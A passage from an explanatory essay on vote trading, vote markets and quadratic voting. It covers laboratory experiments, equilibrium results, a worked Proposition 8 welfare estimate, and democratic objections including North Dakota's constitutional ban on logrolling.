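| Proposal A | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 | +1 |
| Proposal B | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 | +1 |
| Proposal C | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 | +3 |
| All three pass | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | +5 |

Under sincere voting, all three proposals pass three to two, and this outcome is the Condorcet winner. Voters 2 and 3 then trade votes on A and B so that only C passes. That hurts voters 4 and 5, who trade votes on the same two proposals and restore the original result. Finally, voters 1 and 3 trade votes on B and C, so that only A passes and total welfare falls from 5 to 1. Voter 3 now holds three of the five votes on B and will not give them up, and nobody can arrange another profitable trade. Voters 2, 4 and 5, a majority of the five, prefer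 the original result but no longer hold enough votes to restore it.

Trading does end at the Condorcet winner, the outcome that beats every other by majority vote, if one exists and the committee has only three members or only two proposals. With three members, any two are a majority, so no pair can gain by leaving that outcome. With two proposals, a profitable trade must reverse both decisions, so the committee can only move between the sincere result and its exact opposite. It settles on whichever of the two a majority prefers, because a majority left worse off by a trade can pool its votes to undo it.

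### Traders who look ahead

Short-sighted traders cause part of the trouble in these examples, so foresight might help. Casella and Palfrey studied far-sighted trading in a companion paper that Casella and Macé summarise. A far-sighted voter accepts a trade only if they prefer the outcome at the end of the chain of trades to the outcome at the time of the trade. A vote allocation is stable if no such chain leads away from it.

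In Riker and Brams's example, voters 2 and 3 would not make the first trade if they foresaw that the sequence would lower their payoffs from 2 to 0. But they would still gain from the two trades that raise their payoffs to 5 and reduce voter 1's to −8.

Foresight generally makes matters worse. Stability is no longer guaranteed, because in some committees no chain of far-sighted trades leads to a stable allocation. Trading also can no longer end at the Condorcet winner, which can only be the result the committee would have reached without trading. Far-sighted voters have no reason to start a chain of trades that ends where it began, whereas short-sighted voters could return to the Condorcet winner by accident. Casella and Macé caution that these results depend on one particular definition of foresight, which they consider extremely demanding and unlikely to describe real people.

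### Vote trading in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey tested the short-sighted model on university students in *Trading Votes for Votes: A Laboratory Study* (2021). The details below are from their earlier draft, *Trading Votes for Votes: An Experimental Study* (2017).

Eighty-five students took part, nearly all of them in groups of 15 that the experimenters divided into committees of five. Each committee traded votes over several rounds. One version of the experiment had two proposals, and two others had three. A screen showed every member's payoffs and votes, and the result if voting took place immediately. For two or three minutes, members could offer a vote on one proposal in exchange for a vote on another. When someone accepted, the person who made the offer saw what the trade would do and could still turn it down, which happened about a third of the time. Each completed trade extended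 the round by ten seconds. The computer then cast each vote for the side its owner preferred. The students earned money according to the results, $36 on average including a $10 fee for turning up.

The final allocation was stable in 76 per cent of rounds with two proposals and 64 per cent of rounds in each version with three. More than 80 per cent of final allocations were at most one trade away from stability. Random trades can also lead to stability, because they may enlarge a majority until no single vote is pivotal, but simulated committees that traded at random did worse than the students in every version. The model also predicted who would gain votes and who would give them up. In all 29 cases where it predicted a change, the average change was in the predicted direction, although the changes were smaller than expected.

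The model was much less successful at predicting individual trades. Only 17 to 26 per cent of trades immediately made both partners better off, though random trading would have produced just 1 to 3 per cent. In every version, over 40 per cent of trades changed neither partner's payoff. Many students seem to have collected votes on the proposals they cared about most, even when those votes made no difference at the time. Casella and Palfrey suspect that these students were guarding against other people's later trades, and estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of trades were essentially random.

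Later trades often undid the gains from earlier ones. In the two versions with three proposals, both partners ended the round better off than just before the trade in 4 and 6 per cent of trades, and both ended it worse off in 12 and 14 per cent. Casella and Palfrey conclude that the students were not far-sighted in the theory's sense.

In every version, the most common final result was the one that sincere voting without trades would have produced, which was also the Condorcet winner. This was true even where the model predicted a different result. Casella and Palfrey attribute this largely to the trades that changed nothing. Once a proposal leads by several votes, no single vote is pivotal, so two people trading one vote each can no longer overturn the majority.

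## The case for quadratic voting

A market usually moves a good to the people who value it most, and Buchanan and Tullock's argument for side payments assumed a perfect market in which voters could buy and sell votes for money. Later economists found that an ordinary market in votes has no price at which supply meets demand, and that trading tends to put the whole decision in one person's hands. Under quadratic voting, people instead buy votes from the government, at a set price that rises with each vote.

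### Three voters and no market price

Ann, Alex and Bob are voting on a proposal that is worth $12 to Ann and $10 to Alex but costs Bob $30. It passes two to one, although it lowers total welfare by $8. If Bob could pay Ann and Alex $13 each for their votes and defeat the proposal, all three would be better off. Ann would have $13 instead of $12, Alex would have $13 instead of $10, and Bob would lose $26 instead of $30.

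*Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) uses this example, with other names, to show why a market cannot produce that deal. Bob needs only one more vote to win, so he will not pay for two.

| Price of a vote | Who wants to sell | Who wants to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Above $30 | Ann and Alex | Nobody |
| $12 to $30 | Ann and Alex | Bob, one vote |
| $10 to $12 | Alex, and then Ann too | Bob, one vote |
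| Below $10 | Nobody | Bob, one vote |

When the price is between $10 and $12, Ann would at first rather keep her vote. But once Alex has sold, Bob holds two of the three votes, so Ann's vote cannot affect the result and she would accept any price for it. Somebody wants to trade and cannot find a partner, whatever the price.

The problem remains even if voters do not know which side the others are on, although economists once thought that this would solve it because nobody could then tell which votes were worthless. Suppose Bob thinks that Ann and Alex are each equally likely to agree or disagree with him. With one vote each, he gets his way 75 per cent of the time, since he loses only if both disagree. A second vote would raise that to 100 per cent, and selling his own would lower it to 50 per cent. He would pay up to a quarter of his $30, or $7.50, for a vote. By the same reasoning, Alex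 would sell for anything above $2.50. After they trade, Bob holds two of the three votes, and the third is worthless again.

### One buyer takes control

Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey made such a market possible to analyse by relaxing the rule that supply must equal demand. In their model, voters may choose at random between buying and selling, supply and demand have to match only on average, and a lottery decides who misses out when they differ. If voters do not know each other's sides, the price in the example is $3. Bob tries to buy a vote, Alex tries to sell one, and Ann tosses a coin because both options are worth $9 to her. Buying a vote lets her decide the outcome, which is worth $12 minus the $3 price, and selling gives her $3 plus an even chance of $12.

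In a vote market with a larger group, the two voters with the most at stake usually try to buy enough votes for a majority, and everyone else tries to sell. If any trade takes place, one of the two ends up deciding the question alone.

The winner of this auction cares a great deal, but may care less than the people on the other side combined. If Bob had only $15 at stake, the price and everyone's behaviour would be the same, even though Ann and Alex have $22 at stake between them. The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each of 101 voters is equally likely to favour either side. Under majority rule, each gets the result they want about 54 per cent of the time. With a market, the voter who takes control always wins and the other 100 win half the time, for an average of 50.5 per cent. Casella and colleagues prove that majority rule beats the market in any sufficiently large group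 of this kind. With 501 voters, the market is better only if the keenest voter has roughly 20 times as much at stake as the typical voter.

They tested the model on students at the California Institute of Technology, in groups of five or nine. Each student began with one vote and had two minutes to trade before the group decided. Prices started too high and fell with practice, usually to a level consistent with the model if the students disliked risk. One student ended up with a majority of the votes less often than predicted, but the rate rose with experience, reaching 80 per cent in the later rounds with groups of five. Total payoffs were very close to the model's predictions.

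### A minority that wins too often

People usually propose vote markets for cases in which everyone knows who is in the minority. In *Democracy Undone*, Casella and Turban (2014) studied that case and found that the voter who cares most on each side tries to buy a majority of all the votes, while everyone else tries to sell. The majority's buyer has to buy votes from allies, who would otherwise sell them to the minority.

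The size of each side then hardly matters. In a large electorate, both buyers almost always try to buy and are equally likely to succeed, so the minority wins half the time whether it makes up 40 per cent of the voters or 10 per cent. The effect is strong even in small groups. If one voter faces eight opponents and intensities are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the lone voter wins at least 33 per cent of the time, even though that voter has more at stake than the other eight combined at most 11 per cent of the time.

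In a large electorate, the market lowers total welfare by 25 per cent compared with majority rule if the minority is a third of the voters, and by more than 40 per cent if it is 15 per cent. These figures assume that the two sides have the same range of intensities, so the larger side nearly always has more at stake in total. Majority rule is then nearly always right, and a market can only do harm. Casella and Turban accept that a market could do better if the minority cared much more on average, which is the situation that most worries critics of majority rule.

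### Managers and party leaders

A vote market can work better if someone organises it. In *Equilibrium and Efficiency in an Organized Vote Market* (1996), Philipson and Snyder imagine a floor manager who sets the price and completes a deal only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. As Casella and Macé explain, every completed deal must then benefit everyone, but requiring unanimous consent also blocks some good deals. Suppose a proposal is worth 1, 1 and 5 to its three supporters, while its two opponents would lose 4 each. Defeating it would raise total welfare by 1. The manager divides the opponents' money equally among the supporters, so the one who gains 5 will not sell unless all three receive at least 5. The opponents would therefore have to pay at least 15 to avoid a total loss of 8.

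Party leaders could instead bargain on behalf of their members. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, assume that each leader knows exactly how much the decision is worth to their own party but not to the other party. The majority will win unless the minority leader buys enough votes. To come out ahead, the minority leader offers less than the decision is worth to the party, and sometimes offers too little for the majority leader to accept. In the version they tested, the best offer is half of what the decision is worth to the minority, so the leaders make a deal only when the decision is worth at least twice as much to the minority as to the majority.

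The experiment compared two setups. In the first, a leader with three votes faced a leader with two. In the second, three voters faced two in an open market. The theory made opposite predictions for the two setups.

| | Minority has more at stake | Minority wins (predicted) | Welfare without trade | Welfare with trade (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders | 50% | 25% | 75% | 94% |
| Open market | 22.5% | 52.5% | 95% | 84% |

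The welfare figures are shares of the highest possible total payoff. The experiment had four sessions with 44 students acting as leaders and six sessions with 85 students in open markets. Trading raised the total payoff above the majority-rule level in every session with leaders, although the minority won too rarely. In every open-market session, the minority won too often and trading lowered the total, though by less than predicted.

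The leaders had more room for improvement partly because of the experiment's design. To keep the students busy, the researchers drew both leaders' stakes from the same range, although one party was larger. Casella and colleagues calculate that if each leader's stake had been the sum of the members' stakes, deals would have been predicted only about 10 per cent of the time.

### Promises that depend on the result

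Voters can also keep their votes and pay each other according to the result. In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency* (2023, revised 2025), Lazrak and Zhang study a committee whose members promise each other money if a reform passes or if it fails. They find that these promises can always lead to the decision with the higher total welfare, even when groups of members can change them together.

Bob could use such promises to defeat the proposal. He could promise Alex $11 if it fails, but Ann could then promise Alex $2 if it passes. Alex would then have $12 by supporting it, and Ann would still have $10. To prevent this, Bob must promise the two of them $22 in total, which is everything they would lose if the proposal failed. They then have nothing to gain by making a deal against him, and Bob is still $8 better off than if the proposal passed.

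The same reasoning can lead supporters of a popular reform to promise to pay their own lukewarm allies so that opponents cannot win them over. Lazrak and Zhang compare these promises to amendments that win over wavering members of Congress, and to earmarks (funds for projects in particular districts). But their result requires that everybody know what everybody else has at stake, that promises be binding, and that nobody withdraw a promise without the recipient's consent. Without the last condition, there may be no stable set of promises. A small committee might come close to meeting these conditions, but thousands of strangers voting in a referendum, the kind of group quadratic voting is meant for, could not.

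### Why the price is quadratic

Suppose that a voter would gain *x* from winning and that each vote raises the chance of winning by *p*. Casting *v* votes is then worth *p·v·x* on average. If *v* votes cost *k·v²*, where *k* sets the general level of prices, the voter wants to make this as large as possible:

*p·v·x − k·v²*

Each small addition to *v* brings *p·x* in expected benefit for every unit added, and costs 2*k·v*. The voter should keep buying until the two are equal, which happens when

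*v* = *p·x* / (2*k*)

If *p* and *k* are the same for everybody, each person's votes are proportional to what they have at stake, so the side with more at stake in total casts more votes and wins. The refund does not change this result. In an early draft, *Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) give each voter an equal share of what the others have paid, so people cannot change their own refunds by buying more or fewer votes.

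Other prices lead to different results. If every vote cost the same, anyone whose *p·x* was above the price would keep buying votes, and everyone else would buy none. The few people who care most would then decide the outcome, much as in an ordinary market. If the price rose faster than the quadratic one, people with intense preferences would buy too few votes. Eguia and Xefteris (2020), whose work Casella and Macé summarise, describe a family of such prices, which a designer can use to give intensity more or less weight.

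The committee of three legislators illustrates the difference. Legislator 1 gains 5 from project A, and the other two lose 2 each, or 3 each in the more expensive version. The table shows what happens at each price if they buy votes according to the formula.

| Cost of *v* votes | Votes are proportional to | Losses of 2 (total +1) | Losses of 3 (total −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.5 | The square of the stake | 25 to 8, passes | 25 to 18, passes |
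| *v*² | The stake | 5 to 4, passes | 5 to 6, fails |
| *v*³ | The square root of the stake | 2.2 to 2.8, fails | 2.2 to 3.5, fails |

Only the quadratic price gives the right answer in both cases. The logroll, by contrast, passed the project either way.

Three real legislators would not vote in proportion to their payoffs, though. Suppose the payoffs are in dollars, *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, and the legislators cast 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 votes. Project A passes by 0.5 to 0.4. Legislator 1 could have won with 0.41 votes and saved 8 cents. Legislator 2 could have spent 6 cents more to cast 0.31 votes and defeated a project that costs Legislator 2 $2. In such a small group, a slightly larger vote either changes the result or has no effect, so *p* is not constant and the formula does not apply.

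A government could also ask people what a decision is worth to them. One such scheme, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges people only if their own answer changes the result, and the charge equals the loss to everyone else. Lalley and Weyl point out that any two people can beat this scheme by both giving an enormous figure. Neither answer then changes the result by itself, so they get their way and pay nothing. Under quadratic voting, people pay for every vote they cast.

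### When the chance is nearly constant

In a large electorate, *p* is almost the same for everyone. Imagine a town of 10,001 people whose stakes in a decision follow a bell curve, with equal numbers for and against. About two-thirds have less than $100 at stake, and hardly anyone has more than $300. If *v* votes cost 20 cents times *v*², someone with $100 at stake should buy one vote. When everyone follows the formula, the other residents' votes usually leave one side ahead by somewhere between 0 and 200 votes, and a single resident faces these odds:

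| Votes bought | Chance of winning | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | $0 |
| 1 | 50.4% | $0.20 |
| 2 | 50.8% | $0.80 |
| 3 | 51.2% | $1.80 |
| 10 | 54.0% | $20 |
| 100 | 84.1% | $2,000 |

Each of the first few votes adds 0.4 percentage points to the buyer's chance of winning. Later votes add less, so 100 votes would give less than the 90 per cent chance that this rate implies. The difference hardly matters, because nobody in the town has enough at stake to spend $2,000 on 100 votes. A resident with $300 at stake would buy three votes for $1.80.

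In *One Man, One Bid* (2017), Goeree and Zhang showed that voting in proportion to intensity is very nearly an equilibrium in a large electorate of this kind, so nobody could gain much by voting differently. Casella and Macé report that Lalley and Weyl (2019) extended the result to many other patterns of preferences, including lopsided ones. Lalley and Weyl proved that the share of possible welfare lost through wrong decisions shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

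Lopsided preferences make the proof harder. If one side is almost certain to win, most people have little reason to buy votes. Someone with extreme preferences on the other side might then buy enough votes to overturn the result, and would not vote in proportion to how strongly they care. Lalley and Weyl show that such people must be too rare to do much harm on average.

Their proof assumes that each voter's preference is independent of everyone else's, which may well be false for voters who share a party, a region or an industry. The result is also about very large electorates. For smaller groups, Casella and Macé cite Chandar and Weyl (2019), who found that quadratic voting generally does better than majority rule and that the losses are limited when it does not. Eguia and colleagues (2019) showed that quadratic voting can also choose the best of several options, at least if voters know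 each other's preferences.

### A referendum and a laboratory

Lalley and Weyl's main example of a decision that majority rule may have got wrong is Proposition 8, the 2008 measure that banned same-sex marriage in California. It passed by 52 per cent to 48. They guessed that the right to marry was worth $100,000 to each voter living in a same-sex couple (0.7 per cent of the population) and $20,000 to each other gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender voter (about 3.3 per cent). That averages $1,360 per person across the whole population.

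They then assumed that the outcome was worth $5,000 on average to everyone else, whichever side they were on. Since these other voters favoured the ban by 52 percentage points to 44, their net support for it was worth $400 per head. On these figures, the ban lowered total welfare. Lalley and Weyl admit that such calculations are guesswork. If the outcome had been worth more than $17,000 on average to the other voters, the ban would have raised total welfare. They argue that this uncertainty is a reason to let people show how much they care by paying for votes.

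Goeree and Zhang tested how people behave when they buy votes at a quadratic price. Casella and Macé report that total welfare in the experiment was significantly higher than under majority rule, and that most of the gain went to voters with moderate preferences, who benefited from the redistribution of other people's payments. Participants did not buy votes quite in proportion to their stakes: those with moderate preferences bought too many and those with extreme preferences bought too few, perhaps because participants focused more on the cost of votes than on the chance of changing the result.

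These errors push the outcome towards that of majority rule, since they make people's votes more equal. The scheme still did better than majority rule. After trying both methods, the participants could choose between them, and 90 per cent of the groups chose to buy votes. That suggests people can learn to like the method, although they were spending small sums on decisions that the researchers had invented. Lalley and Weyl say Goeree and Zhang's original scheme differs slightly from theirs because it requires the organiser and the voters to know how preferences are distributed.

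### Influence follows wealth

How much people will pay for a result depends on their wealth as well as how much they care. Suppose two residents care equally about a decision, but $100 means as much to one as $1,000 does to the other. If the first would pay up to $100 to win, the second would pay up to $1,000 and would buy ten times as many votes. Eguia and Xefteris showed that quadratic voting in a large electorate picks the side with the greater total willingness to pay. That is the side with more welfare at stake only if an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody.

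The quadratic price stops one rich person from outvoting a crowd. At the prices in the town example, 1,000 people can cast one vote each for $200 in total. One opponent would have to pay $200,000 to match them, unless he or she could get other people to buy some of the votes. But the price restrains the rich much less as a group. A hundred of them could match the same crowd by buying ten votes each, for $2,000 in total.

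The refund does not make up for this either. It moves money from people who buy many votes to people who buy few, but the average refund in the town example is only 20 cents, which barely compensates someone who loses $100 because wealthier neighbours could afford more votes.

Posner and Weyl reply that the taboo against buying votes comes from the harm money does when each person has one vote, and that this reasoning does not apply to quadratic voting. They also argue that quadratic voting would produce fairer results than the present system. They founded a company that aimed to sell quadratic voting systems, so they had a financial interest in the idea. Wealth need not distort every decision. If rich and poor are divided in the same way on a question and care about it equally, the extra votes of the rich will roughly cancel out in a large electorate. The objection is much stronger for questions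 on which rich and poor disagree, such as taxes and public services.

Casella and Macé cite Laurence and Sher (2017) for the concern that a vote in which some people spend large sums would lose its democratic legitimacy, even if the right side always won. Giving voters equal credits to spend instead of money would meet both objections.

### Small payments and misjudged chances

In theory, voters in a large electorate should spend very little. A resident with $100 at stake should spend 20 cents in the town of 10,001, and only 2 cents in an electorate of a million with the same spread of preferences. Kaplow and Kominers (2017), as Casella and Macé report, object that people may then buy votes for reasons that have little to do with changing the result. Someone who votes out of duty or enjoys taking a stand could easily spend more than 2 cents, while someone who finds voting a nuisance would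 stay at home.

Changing the price level doesn't affect how much voters spend if they judge their chances correctly. If *k* becomes four times as large, they each buy half as many votes and pay the same as before. Voters who have a fixed idea of their chances each pay *p²x²*/(4*k*), so they spend more when the price is lower. A lower price may bring more of them to vote, but it also brings back the large payments that concern Laurence and Sher.

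Voters may also disagree about how likely a vote is to matter, and anyone who thinks it is twice as likely will buy twice as many votes. In the committee of three, suppose that the two opponents of project A, who lose 2 each, overestimate this chance by half. They would cast three votes each instead of two, and the project would fail by six votes to five even though it raises total welfare. In a large electorate, such mistakes should mostly cancel out if they are equally common on both sides and unrelated to how much people care, but not if one side's campaign convinces its supporters that the result will be close while the other side's supporters believe they have already won.

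Ordinary elections may also register some intensity, because voting takes time and effort and people who care more are more likely to turn out. According to Casella and Macé, Krishna and Morgan (2015) found that majority rule with voluntary voting picks the side with more welfare at stake in large two-way elections if the burden of voting differs from person to person. If that is right, quadratic voting has less to add than a comparison with full turnout suggests. But both results assume that people weigh the burden of voting against their chance of changing the outcome. Models built on that assumption explain changes in turnout well, but are much worse at explaining why millions of people vote at all.

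## The democratic objection to trading votes

Many democratic theorists distrust the deal between legislators 1 and 2, even though it raises total welfare. Under the North Dakota Constitution's *Article IV Legislative Branch*, both legislators would be guilty of bribery. Critics give five main reasons for objecting to such deals: how strongly people care should not count, some groups have nothing to trade, traded votes mislead constituents, laws need reasons that everyone could accept, and a vote does not belong to the person who casts it.

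### Whether intensity should count

One argument is that citizens are equals and should therefore have the same say in every decision they make together. On this view, a rule that gives more weight to people who care more treats some citizens as more important than others. Posner and Weyl, who reject this view, express it by asking what could be fairer, if all citizens are equal, than letting most of them decide.

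But equality may not require the same say in every decision. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, describe two couples choosing between bridge, a film, chamber music on the radio and conversation after dinner. Three of them have only mild preferences, but the fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired and strongly objects to bridge. Kendall and Carey think it is both fairer and more expedient to do what Mr. Smith wants, since that is less likely to start a quarrel. The other three could agree to this without feeling that they counted for less.

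This case is easier than most political ones because the other three give up almost nothing and can see that Mr. Smith is tired. If he claimed to be exhausted every week, they would stop believing him. In a large group of strangers, anyone can claim to feel strongly, so people need to back up the claim by giving something up, as they do when they trade votes or spend credits.

Ignoring intensity can also have much worse results. The political theorist Robert Dahl wrote about the "intensity problem" in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) and, as the political scientist Seth Hill recounts, blamed it for the American Civil War, one of the bloodiest in Western history. But the war also shows why strong feelings shouldn't be treated as a right to prevail. Slaveholders cared intensely about keeping slavery, but the people they enslaved had far more at stake and no votes, so neither majority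 rule nor vote trading could take into account what they stood to lose.

Critics can also reach the same conclusion by pointing out that, to give intensity its proper weight, a group would have to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which nobody knows how to do reliably. But people who trade votes do not need to make this comparison. Legislator 1 only has to know that project A matters more to his or her own district than project B.

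Suppose legislator 1 cared a tenth as much about both projects, with payoffs of 0.5 and −0.2 instead of 5 and −2. Legislator 1 would still gain 0.3 from the deal with legislator 2, so it would still be worth making. Legislator 2 would still gain 3 and legislator 3 would still lose 4, so total welfare would now fall by 0.7. The trade shows what each legislator cares about most, but not how strongly one legislator cares compared with another. Anyone who thinks that welfare cannot be compared between people therefore cannot defend the trade by saying that it raises total welfare, although that view alone gives them no reason to forbid it.

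A defender of trading can also accept that everyone should have an equal say, but measure it over all decisions together. Each legislator starts with one vote on A and one on B. After the deal, legislator 1 in effect has two votes on A and none on B, legislator 2 has the reverse, and legislator 3 still has one of each, so everyone still has two votes in total. Whether this counts as equal treatment depends on whether everyone had a similar opportunity to trade.

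### A minority with nothing to offer

A group that loses on every issue has no pivotal votes to trade. Trading therefore increases the influence only of people who already win sometimes.

Suppose a committee of five votes on a clinic and three other projects, and members 1, 2 and 3 always side together against members 4 and 5. Members 4 and 5 would each gain 10 from the clinic, and the other three would each lose 1. From each of the other projects, members 1, 2 and 3 would each gain 1, and members 4 and 5 would each lose 1. The clinic would raise total welfare by 17, but it fails three to two. Member 4 would support another project in exchange for a vote for the clinic, but the other projects already pass three to two, so their supporters gain nothing from a fourth vote.

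Posner and Weyl distinguish majorities that change from one issue to the next from a stable majority that repeatedly passes laws at the expense of the same minority. Buchanan and Tullock's claim that vote trading protects minorities is much stronger when majorities change. The Southern Democrats in their example about free radio time had allies in Congress who could trade on their behalf. But Southern states at the time kept most Black citizens from voting, which left them little to trade.

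Defenders of trading can reply that it does not make a permanent minority worse off, since members 4 and 5 lose every vote with or without it. But it can hurt a group that wins occasionally, because a trade between other people can overturn one of its few victories. Such a group can sometimes respond with offers of its own, like the generous legislators in Hortala-Vallve's model, but members 4 and 5 cannot, because nobody needs their support.

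But they could also get their clinic by buying a vote. If the payoffs are in dollars, member 4 could pay member 1 $2 for a vote, and members 1, 4 and 5 would all be better off. So the concern about permanent minorities is not always a reason to prefer exchanging votes to selling them.

Equal bargaining power is also hard to define. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas first wrote that the parties to a negotiation should have equal power, and later that they should have an equal opportunity to put pressure on each other. The political theorists Mark Warren and Jane Mansbridge discuss this change in a chapter of Mansbridge and Martin's *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (2013), a report for the American Political Science Association, and point out that people can have equal resources, or an equal opportunity to use them, without having an equal chance of getting their way. Members 4 and 5, for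 example, each have the same vote as everyone else but lose every time.

A veto does not guarantee equality either, because people who would suffer most if the talks failed have more reason to accept bad terms. Warren and Mansbridge still use equal power as a rough test of whether a negotiation is just, because people who have a right to take part should also have the means to do so. By that test, vote trading is fairest in a legislature where every member is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

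### What a voting record tells constituents

Constituents judge representatives partly by how they vote. For the record to be useful, a vote for a bill should mean that the representative supports it. A traded vote does not mean that, so trading makes it harder for constituents to hold their representatives to account.

After the deal in the committee of three, legislator 1's record shows votes for both A and B. Constituents who will lose from B cannot tell from this whether legislator 1 misjudged their interests, did a colleague a favour or got something valuable in return. The vote totals are also misleading, because each project passes two to one even though two of the three districts would be better off without it.

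Defenders of vote trading can reply that constituents care about results. Legislator 1's district ends up 3 better off, and legislator 1 can explain this at the next election. Constituents may not learn much from a single sincere vote either, because a legislator may oppose a bill for going too far or for not going far enough.

This reply depends on legislators disclosing their deals, which they may not want to do. Mansbridge and Martin's report itself recommends private talks, because people who negotiate in public tend to posture. It describes American lawmaking as a three-level game in which members of Congress negotiate with the other side, then have to persuade their own party, and then their constituents. The last step is especially hard for a member who took a firm position during the campaign.

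Legislators could negotiate a deal in private and then announce its terms before the vote. Constituents would then know what their representative gave up and what the district got in return, which is more than they can learn from a list of sincere votes. The objection still applies to deals whose terms stay secret.

The North Dakota Constitution requires legislative committees to meet in public and requires a recorded vote before any bill can become law. A ban on vote trading complements these rules because it is meant to ensure that a recorded vote reflects the legislator's view of the bill. But a ban also gives legislators who trade anyway a strong reason to hide it.

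### Reasons that everyone could accept

Deliberative democrats believe that citizens and their representatives should decide by giving one another reasons. A law binds the people who opposed it, and respecting them requires a justification they could accept. A trade does not provide one. Legislator 1 votes for B because legislator 2 will vote for A, but that gives legislator 3 no reason to help pay for either.

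Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that it is not enough for citizens to assert their power through interest-group bargaining or by voting in elections. For example, they remark that nobody seriously suggested using logrolling to decide whether to go to war.

A criminal trial may be an even clearer case. Posner and Weyl recount how the Athenian Assembly condemned a group of generals to death for failing to rescue survivors after a naval victory. When it later learned that a storm had prevented the rescue, it condemned the generals' accusers. If a citizen had voted to convict the generals in return for someone else's vote on a new harbour, the exchange would have been wrong no matter how much both gained. The generals' guilt did not depend on how strongly anybody felt, whereas the best place for a road depends partly on who needs it and how much.

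The demand for reasons also raises a problem for ordinary voting. Gutmann and Thompson mention that nobody suggested a referendum on the war either, and a count of sincere votes gives the losing side no more justification than a trade does. In 1986 the philosopher Jon Elster sharply distinguished arguing from bargaining and, as Warren and Mansbridge point out, grouped voting with bargaining. Many deliberative democrats have since concluded that people can argue first and then vote. Warren and Mansbridge think arguing can be combined with bargaining too.

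Mansbridge and several co-authors had already argued in 2010 that self-interest belongs in democratic deliberation as long as people also care about fairness. It would be hard to find a fair arrangement if everyone had to pretend they had nothing at stake.

Warren and Mansbridge describe a range of ways to reach agreement, from pure deliberation, in which people are willing to change their minds, to pure bargaining, in which each side tries to give as little and get as much as it can. They call the approaches in between "deliberative negotiation", in which people are open about their interests, justify their positions to each other and look for fair terms.

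Sometimes these negotiations end with nobody giving up anything important. Mary Parker Follett, who introduced this idea in 1925, once wanted a library window closed to avoid a draught, while another reader wanted it open for fresh air. Follett solved this by opening a window in the next room. Warren and Mansbridge see something similar in the 1979 settlement between Egypt and Israel. Both countries wanted the same land, Egypt mainly for sovereignty and Israel mainly for security. A demilitarised zone under Egyptian sovereignty gave each country most of what it wanted.

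Such solutions are rare. More often, each side gives up something it considers minor to get something it considers important. Legislators 1 and 2 do this when they trade votes, so logrolling can be a form of deliberative negotiation if they do it in the right way. When even this is impossible because one side's gain is the other's loss, the two sides can still look for a fair compromise instead of the best terms they can get.

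In *Deliberative and Non-Deliberative Negotiations*, Mansbridge treats the absence of coercive power as the central feature of ideal deliberation. Coercive power here means the ability to change what happens to other people through force or the threat of a penalty. Promising a reward is usually less objectionable. Most logrolls involve promises, but legislators can also use their votes as threats.

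Suppose project A were worth 1 to legislator 2 instead of −2. It would then pass without a deal, giving legislator 1 a payoff of 5. But legislator 2 could threaten to vote against A unless legislator 1 supported B. If legislator 1 gave in, both projects would pass, lowering legislator 1's payoff from 5 to 3 and raising legislator 2's from 1 to 6. Legislator 2 would be threatening to withhold support that legislator 1 would have had anyway, whereas in the original deal legislator 2 offers support that legislator 1 would otherwise lack. Mansbridge accepts that democracies also need negotiations that fall short of the ideal, and would judge them partly by whether the parties have equal power.

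This defence supports the logroll as a fair compromise between legislators 1 and 2, but it is less convincing for legislator 3, whom the logroll leaves worse off by 4. Warren and Mansbridge consider only problems for which some agreement would leave every party better off than the status quo. The logroll would meet that standard if legislators 1 and 2 compensated legislator 3.

Deals in a real legislature may have to include more people than a bare majority of one house. In the United States, a bill usually needs the support of both houses of Congress and the president. But Cathie Jo Martin warns in the same report that political agreements may harm people who are not represented in the negotiations, such as future generations and nonvoters.

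### A vote held in trust

Officials hold their power in trust for the public, and trustees may not trade what they hold for their own benefit. A legislator who exchanges a vote for cash or for a colleague's vote seems to break this rule, so on this argument logrolling is a kind of bribery.

North Dakota law treats vote trading between legislators as bribery. Under the state constitution, a legislator who offers to vote for one measure if a colleague votes for another is guilty of soliciting bribery, even if the colleague refuses. Legislators who make the trade are guilty of bribery, and so is any legislator who votes for a measure to repay a colleague for an earlier vote. The legislature must expel offenders, who can never serve in it again. The offence is also a felony under North Dakota's *Chapter 12.1-12 Bribery*.

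A companion provision, *Article V Section 10* (50 Constitutions), bars a governor from promising to use official influence, or offering to appoint particular people to office, in return for a legislator's vote. It also bars a governor from threatening a legislator with a veto.

North Dakota's bribery chapter makes an exception for "legitimate compromise among public servants", but this does not cover the exchanges that the constitution forbids. Two legislators can therefore compromise on the contents of one bill, but cannot agree to support each other's separate bills. The constitution also restricts bundling by limiting each bill to one subject.

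California's ban is broader because it covers vote trades on the same question as well as on different ones. According to *Western City* magazine's *Everyday Ethics for Local Officials*, offenders face two to four years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, loss of office and a lifetime ban from holding office. Windsor, Colorado, has an ethics code that forbids town officials to promise each other votes. City Ethics' *The Ethics of Vote Trading* calls the code unusual but valuable.

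But the comparison with a trustee does not support a complete ban. Trustees may exchange property for something more valuable, and sometimes have a duty to, as long as the gain goes to the people they serve. If legislator 1's payoffs are those of the district, refusing to trade would leave the constituents worse off by 3. A bribe, by contrast, benefits the legislator, and the constituents may get nothing.

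Whether vote trading is acceptable depends largely on whom legislators are supposed to serve. If legislator 1 owes a duty only to the district, trading votes serves it well. But legislators make laws for everyone, so they may also have a duty to the public as a whole. Legislator 1 would then have to count the loss of 4 to legislator 3's district. A ban like North Dakota's forbids both the original deal, which raises total welfare by 2, and the one with the more expensive projects, which lowers it by 2. A trustee for the whole public who judged deals by total welfare could accept the first but not the second.

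### Paying with votes and paying with money

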